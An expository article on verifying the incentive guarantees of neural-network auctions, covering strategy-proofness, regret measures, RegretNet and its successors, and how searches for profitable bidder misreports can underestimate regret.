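# Verifying the Incentive Guarantees of Learned Mechanisms

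## Incentive guarantees and how violations are measured

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to set the rules of a collective decision when the participants have information that the rule-maker lacks. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that maps the participants' reports to an outcome and payments. The standard example is an auction, which governments and companies use to sell goods such as radio spectrum and advertising space on search engines. The seller wants to know what the goods are worth to each bidder, but each bidder has a reason to understate it. Economists have long addressed this problem by designing auctions in which honest reporting is provably every bidder's best strategy. Since 2017, researchers have also created mechanisms by training neural networks. Most of these *learned mechanisms* have no such proof, so researchers measure how much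 a bidder could gain by lying. It is still unclear how far that measurement can be trusted.

In the usual model, $n$ bidders compete for $m$ items. Values are *private*: each bidder knows what the items are worth to her, while the seller and the rivals know only the probability distribution behind her values. The list of everyone's true values in one instance, $v = (v_1, \dots, v_n)$, is a *valuation profile*, and $v_{-i}$ is the same list without bidder $i$. A *misreport* is a report $b_i$ that differs from the true $v_i$. A bidder's *utility* is the value of what she receives minus what she pays,

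$$u_i(v_i, b) = v_i(g_i(b)) - p_i(b),$$

where $b$ lists all the reports, $g_i(b)$ is the bundle that bidder $i$ gets and $p_i(b)$ is her payment. If the mechanism uses a lottery, both terms are expectations. The mechanism is *individually rational* if an honest bidder never ends up with negative utility, so that she never regrets having turned up.

When bidders can gain by lying, each has to guess how the others will lie. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) notes that it can be difficult even to predict the resulting equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), let alone to design an auction whose equilibria are good. Requiring honesty sacrifices little because, by the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a mechanism in which honest reporting is an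 equilibrium. This second mechanism collects the participants' true values and applies each participant's old strategy on her behalf.

### One item, two auctions

Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 and her only rival bids 0.5. The highest bidder wins, paying the second-highest bid in a second-price auction and her own bid in a first-price auction. Her utility under a few possible bids is as follows.

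| Her bid | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 (honest) | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In the second-price auction, bidding honestly earns her 0.3, and no lie earns more. The rival's bid sets the price, so her own bid decides only whether she wins. If the rival bids less than her value, she wants to win at that price, and an honest bid wins. If the rival bids more, winning would cost her more than the item is worth to her, and an honest bid loses. This argument doesn't rely on the numbers 0.8 and 0.5, so it proves that no lie beats honesty for any value and any rival bid.

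The first-price auction fails the same test. The bidder earns 0 if she bids honestly and 0.29 if she bids 0.51, and her gain approaches 0.3 as her bid falls towards 0.5. Her *regret*, the most she could gain by misreporting while the other report stays fixed, is therefore 0.3. Which misreports are profitable depends on the rival's bid, since a bid of 0.51 would lose against 0.7. Regret is calculated as if she knew the rival's bid when choosing her own, which is why the literature often calls it "ex post regret". Both auctions are individually rational, so that property doesn't imply that honest bidding is optimal.

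### Two standards of honesty

A mechanism is *strategy-proof*, or *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC), if honest reporting is best for everyone whatever the others report:

$$u_i(v_i, (v_i, b_{-i})) \ge u_i(v_i, (b_i, b_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } i, v_i, b_i, b_{-i}.$$

A weaker standard, *Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC), requires only that honesty be best on average over the others' values, if the others are honest:

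$$\mathbf{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i, (v_i, v_{-i}))\big] \ge \mathbf{E}_{v_{-i}}\big[u_i(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i}))\big] \quad \text{for all } i, v_i, b_i.$$

A small variation on the first-price auction is BIC but not strategy-proof. Two bidders have independent values uniform between 0 and 1, and the winner pays half her own report. If the rival is honest, a bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and earns $r(v - r/2)$ on average, which is largest at $r = v$. So the auction is BIC. (This is an instance of the revelation principle, since bidding half one's value is the equilibrium strategy in the ordinary first-price auction with these values.) In the earlier profile, the bidder with value 0.8 reports honestly, pays 0.4 and earns 0.4. Had she known that the rival would report 0.5, she could have reported slightly more than that, paid about 0.25 and earned almost 0.55. Her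 regret is 0.15, so the auction is not strategy-proof.

The halving rule also works only because the values are uniform. Under another distribution the right discount would be different, and a bidder with wrong beliefs about her rivals might gain by lying. Strategy-proofness doesn't require bidders to know how their rivals' values are distributed, and *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026) calls it the more robust standard for this reason. Under standard assumptions, the best DSIC and BIC auctions earn the same revenue for a single item, but with several items the best DSIC auction sometimes earns strictly less. With only one bidder there are no rivals to average over, so the two standards are the same.

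### Regret at one profile, on average and at worst

Let $U_i(r; v)$ be bidder $i$'s utility at valuation profile $v$ if she reports $r$ and everyone else reports honestly. Her regret at that profile is

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{r}\, U_i(r; v) - U_i(v_i; v).$$

The regret $\mathrm{rgt}_i(v)$ is never negative, because the maximum includes the honest report. Where no best lie exists, as in the first-price auction, the maximum stands for the value that the gains approach. *Expected regret* is the average regret over the distribution of profiles, $\mathbf{E}_v[\mathrm{rgt}_i(v)]$. *Maximum regret* is the largest regret of any bidder at any profile, $\max_{i,v} \mathrm{rgt}_i(v)$.

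Expected regret is the average amount a bidder could gain by misreporting her value if she knew the other bids, and maximum regret is the largest such gain at any profile. In the first-price auction with two uniform bidders, expected regret is 1/6 and maximum regret is 1, which a bidder with value 1 approaches when her rival bids nothing. The ratio between the two can be much larger. A mechanism with regret 0.5 at one profile in five hundred and none elsewhere has an expected regret of 0.001, which looks negligible, but a bidder who recognises that she is at one of those profiles can gain 0.5 by misreporting.

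Expected regret measures departure from strategy-proofness, so a BIC mechanism can have substantial expected regret. The half-price auction above has an expected regret of 1/8 for each bidder. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng et al., 2019) observes that when the distribution covers all possible profiles, a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when every bidder's expected regret is zero (strictly, there could still be violations on profiles with total probability zero). This equivalence lets a training procedure pursue strategy-proofness by minimizing expected regret. However, a small positive expected regret gives no useful bound on the worst-case regret.

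The definition also assumes that only one bidder lies while the rest stay honest. Curry and colleagues argue that low expected regret for all bidders still implies approximate strategy-proofness, because any lie a rival might tell is also a report that some honest rival could have made. The average does cover those reports, but it weights each one by how often honest bidders would make it, and rivals who lie will produce a different mix. A bound on maximum regret over all possible reports does not have this weakness.

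Computing regret exactly is hard. If a bidder can make $Q$ possible reports for each of $m$ items, a grid search has to cover $Q^m$ reports (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*). At a precision of 0.001 with ten items, that is about $10^{30}$ reports for one bidder at one profile. Researchers therefore use two substitutes. *Estimated regret* is the largest gain that a search for misreports has found, so it may be lower than the true regret but never higher. *Certified regret* is a proven upper bound on the true regret and may exceed it.

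### What Myerson solved, and what remains

Designing an honest auction is easy, since the second-price auction is one. The hard problem is to find the honest auction that earns the seller the most. Roger Myerson solved it for a single item in 1981. Each value $v$ has a *virtual value*

$$\phi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F(v)$ is the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$ and $f$ is the density. The subtracted term reflects what the seller must leave to bidders with higher values so that they do not pose as this one. In the standard case where $\phi$ rises with $v$, the optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it is positive, and charges her the lowest report with which she would still have won. For values uniform between 0 and 1, $\phi(v) = 2v - 1$, which is positive above 0.5, so the optimum is a second-price auction with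 a minimum price of 0.5. Against a rival at 0.3, the bidder from the example would pay 0.5 instead of 0.3, and honesty would still be her best strategy.

No solution this simple exists for several items. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (Giannakopoulos and Hahn, 2026) describes the problem as generally unsolved even with one bidder. The optimum can require lotteries or an infinitely long *menu*. A menu is a list of bundles with prices, and the bidder gets the entry that is best for her according to her report. In one solved case, a single bidder has independent uniform values for two items. Selling each item at its best price of 0.5 earns 0.5 on average. The optimal menu offers either item for 2/3 and both for about 0.86, and it earns 0.549.

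Simple truthful auctions can serve as a fallback, but they may earn less revenue. For one bidder with independent item values that add up across a bundle, Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that the better of two simple schemes, selling the items separately or selling them all as one bundle, always earns at least 40% of the optimal revenue. They also construct a case in which the optimum is about 2.19 times as large as either scheme's revenue, so a seller who uses only these schemes can lose more than half of the optimum.

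The optimal strategy-proof auction for two bidders and two items remains unknown in general, and You and colleagues still listed it as open in January 2026. The newest progress came in October, when Liu and colleagues gave an explicit optimal auction for any number of bidders and items when the values are independent draws from one distribution with only two levels, low and high. If any bidders report an item as high, one of them gets it at the high price. The items that nobody reports as high go together to the bidder with the most items that she alone reports as high. If her virtual value for them is not positive, they stay unsold. Liu and colleagues also show that when the numbers of value levels and bidders can both grow, finding the optimum is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems), even with only two items.

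For small cases, a computer can find the optimum directly. The designer restricts values to a grid and writes honesty as a linear constraint for every profile and every possible lie. The resulting linear program grows quickly. With two bidders, three items and five levels per value, it had about four million constraints and took Dütting and colleagues 69 hours to solve. Training a neural network on the same setting took just over nine hours and gave an auction with lower regret. The practical case for learned mechanisms is that they can handle settings where theory has no formula and exact optimisation does not finish.

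### Derived and learned mechanisms

A derived mechanism comes with a proof, like the one for the second-price auction, that covers every possible report. It counts as derived regardless of how its inventors arrived at it. Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-6 Pro write out detailed proofs and do much of the technical work on the two-item hardness result, but their auction is still a derived mechanism because a reader can check the proof line by line.

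A learned mechanism is the output of an optimisation, and a network's weights are hard to analyse with a short proof by cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, attributes the difficulty to the logical form of the guarantee, since strategy-proofness is a claim about all bidders, all profiles and all deviations. Most training methods replace it with a penalty on the regret found at sampled profiles. The evidence then covers only the profiles sampled and the misreports the search found. The sample can miss a rare profile with high regret, and the search can stop at a misreport that gains the bidder little when a much more profitable one exists. Some learned mechanisms avoid this problem because their designers build strategy-proofness into the form of the rules, usually by accepting a narrower class of mechanisms or extra computation.

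*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) proves that, for two bidders and two items with uniform values, no strategy-proof, individually rational auction can earn more than 0.892 on average. The bound comes from a weighted combination of the honesty constraints. The best strategy-proof auction so far earns 0.876. RegretNet, the neural network of Dütting and colleagues, earns 0.908 with a reported violation of only 0.001, so its revenue exceeds the bound by about sixteen times the reported violation.

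The same thing happens where theory supplies the exact optimum. In an instance that Jiang and colleagues tested, with two bidders, two items and values of either 3 or 7, the highest revenue a strategy-proof mechanism can earn is 12.7400, and RegretNet's reported revenue was 12.8052. In both cases the revenue figure assumes that bidders report honestly to a mechanism that gives them some reason not to. Neither that figure nor the average regret shows how much the seller would collect from bidders who act on that reason.

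## Training a neural network to act as an auction

Many later learned auctions extend RegretNet, a method that dates from June 2017. Dütting and colleagues published its final version in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2024. RegretNet represents an auction as a function from bids to allocations and payments. Training adjusts the function's parameters on sampled valuation profiles until revenue is high and estimated regret is low. The function's construction guarantees that the auction never sells the same item twice and that an honest bidder never loses by taking part. It does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, which depends entirely on training.

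### From bids to an allocation and payments

The input is the full list of bids, where $b_{ij}$ is bidder $i$'s report for item $j$. It goes into two separate networks. The allocation network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each bidder and item, plus a dummy score $s_{0j}$ for leaving item $j$ unsold. A softmax function then turns the scores for each item into probabilities:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=0}^{n} e^{s_{kj}}}.$$

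If two bidders have scores of 2 and 1 for an item and the dummy score is 0, the bidders get the item with probabilities 0.67 and 0.24, respectively, and it stays unsold with probability 0.09. The probabilities for an item always sum to one, so the network cannot over-allocate it, whatever its weights are.

The payment network outputs one fraction $\tilde p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and the bidder pays that fraction of what her allocation is worth according to her own bids:

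$$p_i = \tilde p_i \sum_{j} z_{ij} b_{ij}.$$

An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her allocation is worth to her, a property called individual rationality. The property also holds after the lottery assigns the items, because the seller can charge her the fraction $\tilde p_i$ of her bid on each item she wins, which leaves her expected payment unchanged.

Under this payment formula, a bidder could lower her price by bidding less if the fraction stayed fixed. A strategy-proof auction must cancel this effect. In a second-price auction with a rival bid of 0.5, for example, the winner pays 0.5 whether she bids 0.8 or 0.9, so the fraction must fall from 0.625 to 0.556 as her bid rises. RegretNet has to learn such adjustments at every profile.

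This design is for additive bidders, who value a bundle at the sum of their values for its items. For bidders with arbitrary values over bundles, Dütting and colleagues use a version that outputs a probability for every bundle, so the number of outputs doubles with each extra item.

### Why train on average regret?

Training aims to maximize average revenue while keeping every bidder's expected regret at zero. Regret is never negative, so if its average is zero, bidders can profit from lying only on a set of profiles with probability zero.

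If the distribution has *full support*, meaning that every region of possible profiles has positive probability, then a continuous mechanism with zero expected regret is strategy-proof on the whole range of values. RegretNet's outputs change continuously with the bids, and so does the highest utility available from any misreport in a closed, bounded range. If regret at some profile were $\varepsilon > 0$, it would therefore exceed $\varepsilon/2$ throughout some neighbourhood of that profile. Because the distribution has full support, this neighbourhood has some probability $q > 0$, so expected regret would be at least $q\varepsilon/2$, which is not zero.

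The same inequality shows what goes wrong when expected regret is merely small. An average of $\delta$ implies only that $\varepsilon \le 2\delta/q$, and $q$ can be tiny. It tends to shrink as the auction grows, even if regret changes gently from one profile to the next. Suppose regret peaks at height $M \le 1$ in one corner of the space of profiles and falls by one unit per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any single value. If a profile consists of $d$ independent uniform values, average regret is

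$$\frac{M^{d+1}}{d+1}.$$

With two bidders and two items, $d = 4$, and a peak of 0.35 gives an average of about 0.001. With three bidders and ten items, $d = 30$, and a peak of 0.9 gives an average of about 0.0012. The larger auction can therefore have a much worse violation with nearly the same average.

### One training step

RegretNet replaces the constraint with a penalty. For a batch of $B$ profiles, network weights $w$ and estimated average regret $\hat R_i(w)$ for bidder $i$, the loss is

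$$C_\rho(w;\lambda) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\ell=1}^{B}\sum_i p_i^w(v^{(\ell)}) + \sum_i \lambda_i \hat R_i(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \hat R_i(w)^2.$$

This is an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard tool for constrained optimization. The first term is negative revenue. Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ weights bidder $i$'s regret, and $\rho$ sets the weight of an extra quadratic penalty. In the original experiments, one iteration went as follows.

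1. Take 128 valuation profiles and compute the outcome under honest reports. Suppose that in one profile a bidder values two items at 0.8 and 0.4, gets them with probability 0.67 and 0.25, and pays the fraction 0.7. Her allocation is worth 0.636, she pays 0.445, and her utility is 0.191.
2. Search for each bidder's best misreport with 25 steps of gradient ascent on her utility, holding the weights and the other reports fixed. Suppose the search for this bidder ends at reports of 0.6 and 0.3, which win the items with probability 0.60 and 0.20 at the same payment fraction. She now pays 0.294 for an allocation that is really worth 0.56 to her. Her utility is 0.266, so her estimated regret is 0.075.
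3. Hold the misreports fixed and take one gradient step on the weights. The revenue term pushes payments up. The regret terms push up her utility from honesty and push down her utility from the misreport.
4. Save the misreports as starting points for the next time the same profiles come round.
5. After every 100 batches, raise each multiplier by the rule $\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho \hat R_i(w)$.

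Training ran for up to 80 passes through a set of 640,000 profiles, with 5,000 iterations per pass. The weight $\rho$ started at 1 and rose every two passes. Since true regret is never negative, the multipliers effectively only go up, and the penalty for a persistent violation keeps growing. In the recorded training curves, revenue dominates at first and regret falls later.

The searches over misreports and over weights are both non-convex problems, so either can miss the best solution. The search over misreports matters more for the incentive guarantee, because a profitable misreport that it misses adds nothing to the loss and can remain after training.

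Dütting and colleagues also tried replacing the gradient search with 100 random misreports per profile. Training was about four times faster and gave comparable results in small auctions. With ten items, regret was higher because 100 random points cover the space of ten-dimensional reports too thinly.

### The original results

The test used 10,000 new profiles and a much more extensive search, which ran 2,000 gradient steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the largest gain. The reported regret is the average of these gains over bidders and profiles. For all results in the table below, bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

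| Setting | RegretNet revenue | Revenue for comparison | Reported regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.554 | 0.550 (optimum) | below 0.001 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.878 | 0.862 (best strategy-proof baseline) | below 0.001 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.541 | 5.310 (separate Myerson auctions) | below 0.002 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 6.778 | 6.716 (separate Myerson auctions) | below 0.005 |

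The two-bidder baseline is the best auction that earlier researchers found by computer search over two parametrized families of strategy-proof auctions. The results were striking at the time for a method that started with no auction theory beyond the definitions. The learned allocation rules also looked much like the known optimal ones, with somewhat blurred boundaries.

The linear program mentioned earlier, for two bidders and three items, had higher reported revenue than RegretNet, 1.53 against 1.291, but it reached that figure by violating its own constraints. It rounded every real value to the nearest of five levels, so a bidder could end up paying more than her items were worth. Its average violation of individual rationality was 0.027 and its regret was 0.019. The program did not finish within a week on finer grids, so the comparison uses a very coarse grid and gives little indication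 of how RegretNet would compare with an exact optimum.

### How much revenue can a little regret buy?

RegretNet satisfies individual rationality by design, so if its true expected revenue exceeds the strategy-proof optimum, it must violate strategy-proofness. Dütting and colleagues therefore describe its auctions as only approximately incentive compatible. For auctions with one bidder, they also built RochetNet, a menu-based network that is exactly strategy-proof. It earned revenue of 0.550, compared with 0.554 for RegretNet.

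Revenue 0.004 above the optimum is only weak evidence that bidders can profit by lying, since the standard error of average revenue over 10,000 profiles is also about 0.004 in this setting. Revenue below the optimum doesn't show that an auction is truthful, because a mechanism can raise little revenue and still let bidders profit by lying.

No optimal auction was known for two bidders and two items, so Dütting and colleagues compared the learned auction with baselines. It earned 0.016 more than the best baseline, or about 1.9%, with regret below 0.001. They argued that the gain was real because regret below 0.001 had come with only 0.004 of extra revenue, or 0.72%, in the one-bidder case. They thought it "highly unlikely" that so little regret could explain the gain.

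This reasoning assumes that each additional unit of regret adds roughly the same amount of revenue, and later evidence contradicts that. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, trained RegretNet on the one-bidder, two-item auction with penalty settings meant for three bidders and ten items. The network earned revenue of 0.573 with reported regret of 0.0012. Its revenue exceeded the optimum by about 0.024, which is twenty times the reported regret and more than the gain that the original argument was meant to defend.

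There is a theoretical limit for a single bidder, which Rahme and colleagues take from earlier work and attribute to Nisan. Start with any auction that has expected revenue $P$ and expected regret $R$. Turn all its possible outcomes into a menu, discount every price by a fraction $\varepsilon$, and let the bidder choose. She has no reason to lie now, because she gets the entry that is best for her anyway. She might switch to a cheaper entry, but the discount is worth more on expensive ones, which limits how far down she goes. If she used to pay $p(v)$ and had regret $r(v)$, the undiscounted price of her new choice is at least $p(v) - r(v)/\varepsilon$. Average revenue is then at least

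$$(1-\varepsilon)\left(P - \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

and the best discount, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{R/P}$, gives a strategy-proof auction that earns at least $(\sqrt P - \sqrt R)^2$.

Because of the square roots, a small regret can account for a lot of revenue. With $P = 0.554$ and $R = 0.001$, the formula guarantees only 0.508. Conversely, if the optimum is 0.549, the formula allows an auction with regret 0.001 to earn as much as 0.597. This is a worst case, and RegretNet was far from it. Still, the formula does not support the idea that regret of 0.001 is too small to matter for a gain of 0.016. It is an open problem whether the formula holds for several bidders under strategy-proofness, though a version is known for Bayesian incentive compatibility.

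A separate calculation gives better evidence that the two-bidder gain was mostly real. *Beckmann's approach to multi-item multi-bidder auctions* (Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues, 2022) numerically computes the optimal Bayesian incentive compatible auction. With two bidders and two uniform items, it earns about 0.881, which is 5.7% more than the 0.833 from selling each item in its own optimal auction. Every strategy-proof auction is also Bayesian incentive compatible, so none can earn more than that. RegretNet's original 0.878 is just below this limit, but the 0.908 listed for it in *GemNet* (2024), a paper on an exactly strategy-proof network for several bidders, is well above it. The original figure is therefore not evidence of a violation by itself, and a strategy-proof auction might earn nearly as much. *GemNet* similarly concludes that if its own auctions are close to optimal,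 RegretNet's revenue is not far above the optimum.

### ALGNet: a second network that proposes the lies

Rahme and colleagues criticized RegretNet's training for two reasons. First, they found that results depend heavily on how fast the penalties grow, which takes five settings to specify. When they trained the auction for five bidders and ten items with the settings meant for one bidder and two items, revenue dropped from 6.749 to 4.768. Second, the loss gives no stable way to compare two auctions. An auction with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02 can rank above or below one with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01, depending on the current multipliers, so the ranking can change during training.

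Their alternative, ALGNet, borrows the one-bidder formula and uses the fixed loss

$$-(\sqrt P - \sqrt R) + R,$$

where $P$ and $R$ are now total revenue and total regret over all bidders. The first part ranks auctions by the revenue that would remain after the discount repair, and by this measure the second auction in the example wins. The added $R$ pushes slightly harder against regret and sped up training in practice. For several bidders the formula is only a conjecture, but a loss function needs to work and doesn't need a proof.

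ALGNet also replaces the separate search at every profile with a second network, the misreporter, which learns to map each profile to a misreport for every bidder. This works because similar profiles usually have similar best lies. The misreporter takes 100 steps to raise the bidders' utility from lying, then the auction network takes one step on its own loss, and the cycle repeats. The procedure sometimes resets the misreporter to random weights early on, which also speeds up training.

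ALGNet's revenue was about the same as RegretNet's. With two bidders and two items, ALGNet earned 0.879 on average over five runs, with regret of about 0.0006. With five bidders and ten items, it earned 6.781, compared with RegretNet's 6.778. The main improvement is that ALGNet takes less effort to train. However, its incentive guarantee also depends on how well the misreporter finds profitable lies. If the misreporter adapts too slowly to changes in the auction, or learns a lie that works on most profiles but misses better ones on the rest, the auction network trains against a regret figure that is too low.

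### RegretFormer: attention and a regret budget

In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) changed both RegretNet's architecture and its loss. RegretNet takes the bids as one fixed-length list, so it has to learn that swapping two identical bidders should just swap their outcomes. Their RegretFormer uses attention layers, which recompute each bid's features as a weighted mix of other bids' features. One layer mixes bids on the same item, and another mixes bids from the same bidder. The same weights apply to every bid, so the order of bidders and items makes no difference, and a single network can handle auctions of different sizes.

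The new loss lets the designer state how much regret is acceptable. The designer picks a budget $R_{\max}$ as a share of revenue, and training minimizes $-\sum_i P_i + \gamma \sum_i \hat R_i$, where $P_i$ is average revenue from bidder $i$. After each step on the weights, the multiplier changes by

$$\gamma \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \gamma + \gamma_\Delta\left[\log\frac{\sum_i \hat R_i}{\sum_i P_i} - \log R_{\max}\right]\right),$$

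with $\gamma_\Delta$ as the step size. If the budget is 0.1% of revenue and estimated regret is at 0.2%, the multiplier rises by $\gamma_\Delta \log 2$. If regret is at 0.05%, it falls by the same amount. The budget starts loose and tightens during training, because a tight budget at the start can trap the network in an auction with almost no regret and almost no revenue.

Ivanov and colleagues used the same budget-related settings in all their experiments, which RegretNet's loss doesn't allow. At equal budgets, RegretFormer consistently earned more than RegretNet. RegretNet's multipliers keep rising as long as the search finds any regret. With a budget, the multiplier falls whenever the estimated regret is below the budget, so a designer who sets it at 0.1% should expect an auction with roughly that much estimated regret. The misreports still come from a gradient search inside the training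 loop, which can miss profitable ones, so the true regret can exceed the budget without the multiplier rising.

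## Searching for profitable misreports in trained auctions

After training, researchers freeze the network, draw new valuation profiles and search for misreports that increase a bidder's utility. Regret is the most a bidder can gain by misreporting, so any gain the search finds is a lower bound on it. If a misreport gains the bidder 0.05, for example, regret at that profile is at least 0.05. Anyone with the network can confirm the gain by running the auction on the honest report and on the false one. A search that finds no profitable misreport does not prove that regret is zero, because it may have missed one. The average gain found over a test set is likewise a lower bound on average regret over that set, so when two searches give different figures for the same network and profiles, the higher one is closer to the truth.

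Dütting and colleagues say in a footnote that their search for misreports "has a flavor of adversarial learning", in which a model trains against inputs chosen to make it fail. Rahme and colleagues compare their misreporter to generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another tries to spot them. They add that the auction game, unlike the game between those two networks, is not zero-sum.

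### What a gradient search can miss

The standard search picks $L$ random starting reports for a bidder at a given profile and improves each of them in $R$ steps of gradient ascent,

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \gamma\, \nabla_{b_i} u_i(v_i, (b_i, v_{-i})),$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size. It then keeps the report with the highest utility. All three settings affect the result.

Suppose a bidder's gain rises with slope 2 as she increases one report, peaks at 0.3 when the report is 0.60, and then falls at the same rate. With a step size of $\gamma = 0.1$, a search that starts at 0.55 moves by 0.2 to 0.75. The slope there is $-2$, so the next step returns to 0.55, and the search alternates between the two points and never finds a gain above 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.001$, it moves by 0.002 per step and reaches the peak in 25 steps. The smaller step size does worse on a gentle slope. If the slope is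 0.1, 300 steps with $\gamma = 0.001$ move the report by only 0.03, which $\gamma = 0.1$ covers in three steps. Many implementations use an optimizer that rescales the steps, which changes these numbers, but the trade-off remains.

Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby local maximum, so whether it finds the most profitable misreport depends on where it starts. Suppose it succeeds only when the starting report for each item falls in a particular half of that item's range. With two items, a random start succeeds with probability 1/4, and at least one of ten starts succeeds about 94% of the time. With ten items, the probability per start falls to 1/1024, and 300 random starts all fail about 75% of the time.

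### Four networks, four searches

You et al. ran the official code of four auction networks and found that each used a different search for profitable misreports. CITransNet, the only one of the four not yet described here, uses attention layers and also takes background information about bidders and items as input.

| Network | Starting points | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
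| ALGNet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

Published regret figures for these networks are therefore not comparable, since a weaker search makes an auction look more truthful. To measure the effect, You et al. took three of the networks, trained for three bidders and ten items with uniformly distributed values, and tested each with all three networks' search settings. They left out CITransNet because its bidders' values follow a different distribution.

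| Auction tested | RegretNet's settings | ALGNet's settings | RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGNet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

ALGNet's estimated regret triples under RegretNet's settings. RegretFormer's rises from 0.00517 to 0.144, a factor of 28, under ALGNet's settings, an increase You and colleagues attribute to the finer steps. With the same fine steps, however, the search finds only a quarter of the known regret in RegretNet. So none of the three searches is the strongest on every network, and a search that uses more computation does not reliably find more regret. On RegretFormer, the search with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps found less than a tenth as much regret as the one with 300 starts and 300 steps. An evaluator who has run several searches should report the highest result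 for each auction.

You and colleagues then varied the number of starts and steps on ALGNet while keeping its step size.

| Starts | Steps | Regret, 3 bidders, 10 items | Hours | Regret, 5 bidders, 10 items | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0.00014 | 0.6 | 0.00015 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.00156 | 2.0 | 0.00261 | 9.1 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 0.00463 | 6.3 | 0.00510 | 31.3 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 0.00467 | 13.9 | 0.00516 | 62.7 |
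| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.00478 | 47.6 | 0.00524 | 216.9 |

Here the number of steps matters far more than the number of starts. With three bidders, going from 300 to 1,000 steps triples the estimate, while going from 300 to 1,000 starts at 2,000 steps adds about 2%. ALGNet's usual search stopped too early. With five bidders, the three-hour search gives an estimate 35 times lower than the nine-day search, so saving computing time also makes the auction look better.

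You et al. describe the longest search's estimate of 0.00524 as the true regret because the estimates had levelled off by then. That claim is too strong, since a plateau shows only that more steps of the same kind no longer help. A different search could still find a more profitable misreport.

### Lying about one item at a time

A faster check comes from restricting the lies. Let $\mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}(v)$ be the most that bidder $i$ can gain by changing her report on item $j$ alone, while her other reports stay honest. Each of these reports is also among those that the definition of regret covers, so a maximum over all reports is at least as large as a maximum over these few:

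$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v) \ge \max_j \mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}(v).$$

The right side takes little computation. At a precision of 0.001 with ten items, a grid search tries about 10,000 reports for a bidder at one profile, instead of the $10^{30}$ that a full grid needs. The search also has no step size or starting points to tune. For ALGNet with three bidders and ten items, You et al. got a bound of 0.00217 in about five minutes. ALGNet's usual search had taken two hours and found 0.00156, so it had missed gains available from lying about a single item. With five bidders, the bound was 0.00249 and the usual search found 0.00248, which is much weaker evidence of missed gains.

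The bound is loose when the best lie involves several items. You and colleagues therefore also approximate regret by the sum of the single-item gains, $\sum_j \mathrm{rgt}_{i,j}(v)$. This sum can overestimate regret, but by at most a factor of $m$, because each of its $m$ terms is at most the true regret. In their two-item auctions, where a search of the full grid is feasible, the sum was equal to or slightly above the grid result. With two bidders, for instance, it was 0.00077 and the grid search gave 0.00072. Despite these results, the sum is not a safe upper estimate of regret.

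For example, a deliberately flawed auction might have one bidder and two items, with the bidder always getting both. She pays 0.4 if both her reports are at least 0.5, pays 0.5 if only one is, and pays nothing if neither is. An honest bidder never pays more than the items are worth to her. In this example, she values each item at 0.8.

| Report on item 1 | Report on item 2 | Price | Her utility |
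|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Lying about either item alone lowers her utility by 0.1, so both single-item regrets and their sum are zero. Lying about both raises her utility by 0.4. The error remains after averaging over profiles. With independent uniform values, expected regret in this auction is 0.35, while the item-by-item sum averages 0.30.

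You et al. acknowledge that the sum is not a strict upper bound; only certified regret gives one. They expect large underestimates only in auctions that severely violate strategy-proofness, where the reports on different items interact strongly. But those are the auctions that are most important to detect.

### A search with better starting points

The single-item results are more useful as a guide to where a gradient search should begin. You and colleagues first find the best misreport for each item on the grid, with the other reports honest. They then run gradient ascent from five kinds of starting points:

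- the report that combines the best single-item misreports for all items;
- the $m$ reports that use one of those misreports and are otherwise honest;
- $k$ copies of the combined report with random noise added;
- $k$ copies of the honest report with random noise added;
- $k$ completely random reports.

This makes $1 + m + 3k$ starting points. The tests of RegretNet and ALGNet used $k = 0$, which gives 11 starts with ten items. Testing RegretFormer required $k = 80$, or 251 starts, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. Since reports range from 0 to 1, noise of that size scatters the starting points widely.

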